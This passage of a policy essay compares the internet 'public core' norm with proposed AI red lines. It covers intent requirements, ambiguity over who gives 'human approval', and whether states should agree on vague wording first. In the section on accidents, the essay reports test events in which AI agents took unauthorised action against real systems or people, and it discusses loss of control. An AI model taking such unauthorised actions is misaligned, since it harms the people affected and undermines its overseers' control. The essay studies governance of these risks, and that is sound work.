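Governments give up very little by following the public core norm, which protects systems they all already use. The capability-based red lines, by contrast, would stop companies and states from building things they want. In the same essay in which they ask for limits, OpenAI's leaders write that "countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems".

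The comparison therefore works best for red lines that limit how AI is used and preserve current practice, such as human control over nuclear launch. It is a poor guide to whether states would accept a ban on self-improving AI. A red line on AI capabilities would probably not be worth having if it required as little of states as the public core norm does.

One counterargument is that some of the companies that would have to hold back are now asking for a rule. Besides OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company may want to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone, the same difficulty that Broeders faced with states. A common limit would solve that problem for the companies that joined, but it would not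 restrain a competitor that stayed out, and no company can promise restraint on behalf of its government.

### Accidents and the word "intentionally"

The GCSC's intent requirement meant that typing errors did not violate the norm. This was reasonable because engineers can usually correct a leaked route within hours. But many AI red lines are about accidents, such as losing control of an AI system, which hardly anyone would do on purpose.

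Schwab and colleagues report that in tests in the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, over ten runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Two leading developers published similar accounts. The testers meant to measure what the agents could do, so they would not have violated a norm that prohibits only intentional harm, as the public core norm does. The agents' own intent would not matter, because the norm addresses people and organisations.

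"Knowingly allow" would cover some of these cases. A developer that saw such results and went ahead without changing anything would be knowingly allowing the next incident. But a developer that never ran the test wouldn't know about the problem and so wouldn't violate the clause, which gives developers a reason not to test. The GCSC accepted this gap for the internet, but accepting it for AI would be a serious mistake, because testing is the main way anyone finds out what a model can do.

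Drafters could replace intent with a duty to show in advance that a system is safe, as both the Beijing scientists and OpenAI's leaders have suggested. This would cover accidents but lose support, since some governments resist even a duty to stop attacks they know about. It also assumes that developers can produce the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why this is hard. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended setting. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts disagree on what it is. Depending on how strict they are, regulators could treat that uncertainty as grounds for a ban or accept almost any document.

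A first violation may also matter more for an AI red line than for the public core norm, because engineers can usually repair damage to the public core. Schwab and colleagues single out loss of control and CBRN weapons as the areas where harm is hardest to reverse or contain. After a violation in one of those areas, there might be no second chance to apply the norm better.

### Whose approval counts as human approval

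Russia turned "public core" into an argument for government control of the internet partly because "public" can mean the state. "Human" is similarly ambiguous in the AI red lines. The Beijing line requires "explicit human approval" without specifying who must give it. That wording would let a government argue that approval means a licence from its own ministry, and use the line to justify controlling which models its citizens may have. It would also let a company argue that one engineer's standing permission is enough.

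The term "human control" has the same weakness, and it appears in nearly every official text on the subject. Drafters could specify whose approval is required. They could also state in the red line itself that it gives governments no authority over what lawful AI systems may say. The GCSC left its equivalent reservation out of the norm.

Numerical limits are much harder to reinterpret in this way. Anyone would struggle to read a log-perplexity of 0.7 as a claim about sovereignty, but developers may game the number.

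### Whether to agree on vague lines first

Broeders advised introducing the concept of the public core into diplomacy before defining its boundaries, and the UN accepted the idea only in its vaguest form. Advocates of AI red lines could also start with a broad statement, such as that people must keep control of how AI improves itself. This might win wide support now, and governments could work out the thresholds later.

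Vague agreement has some uses. After the Viasat attack, for example, European governments could hold Russia to expectations it had accepted. Broad wording also lasts longer. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought any threshold fixed today would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and the short time that training compute served as a measure of danger suggests he may be right. An agreed phrase can also give a technical body its mandate, so that experts work out the details of a decision governments have already made.

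The argument against starting with a vague red line is that states may never make it precise. They have not done so with the UN's 2021 wording on the internet. In the meantime, each state decides for itself what the line means, and the four versions of loss of control that Schwab and colleagues found suggest how widely their interpretations can differ.

AI also leaves less time for a norm to reach states. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR of the 13 models in OpenAI's data, estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross the window between 0.70 and 0.68 at the earlier rate, and would take about seven weeks at the later one. The recent trend rests on only a few models and may not last, but even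 eleven months is shorter than the more than three years the public core norm took to get from New Delhi into a UN report.

Whether vague wording is acceptable depends partly on the red line. It does little harm where states already comply and a breach would be obvious, as with an AI system launching a nuclear weapon. For AI self-improvement, where companies move closer to the line each month without outsiders being able to see it, vague wording on its own would probably not restrain anyone.

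Drafters could put a general prohibition in the main text and provisional thresholds in an annex, which a named body would revise on a fixed schedule. It matters what happens if that body cannot agree, because if the old thresholds then lapse, a state or company that wants no limit only has to block the revision. Keeping them in force until the body replaces them would give everyone who finds them outdated a reason to negotiate. The GCSC's definition had no such rule, and governments lost nothing by ignoring the definition.
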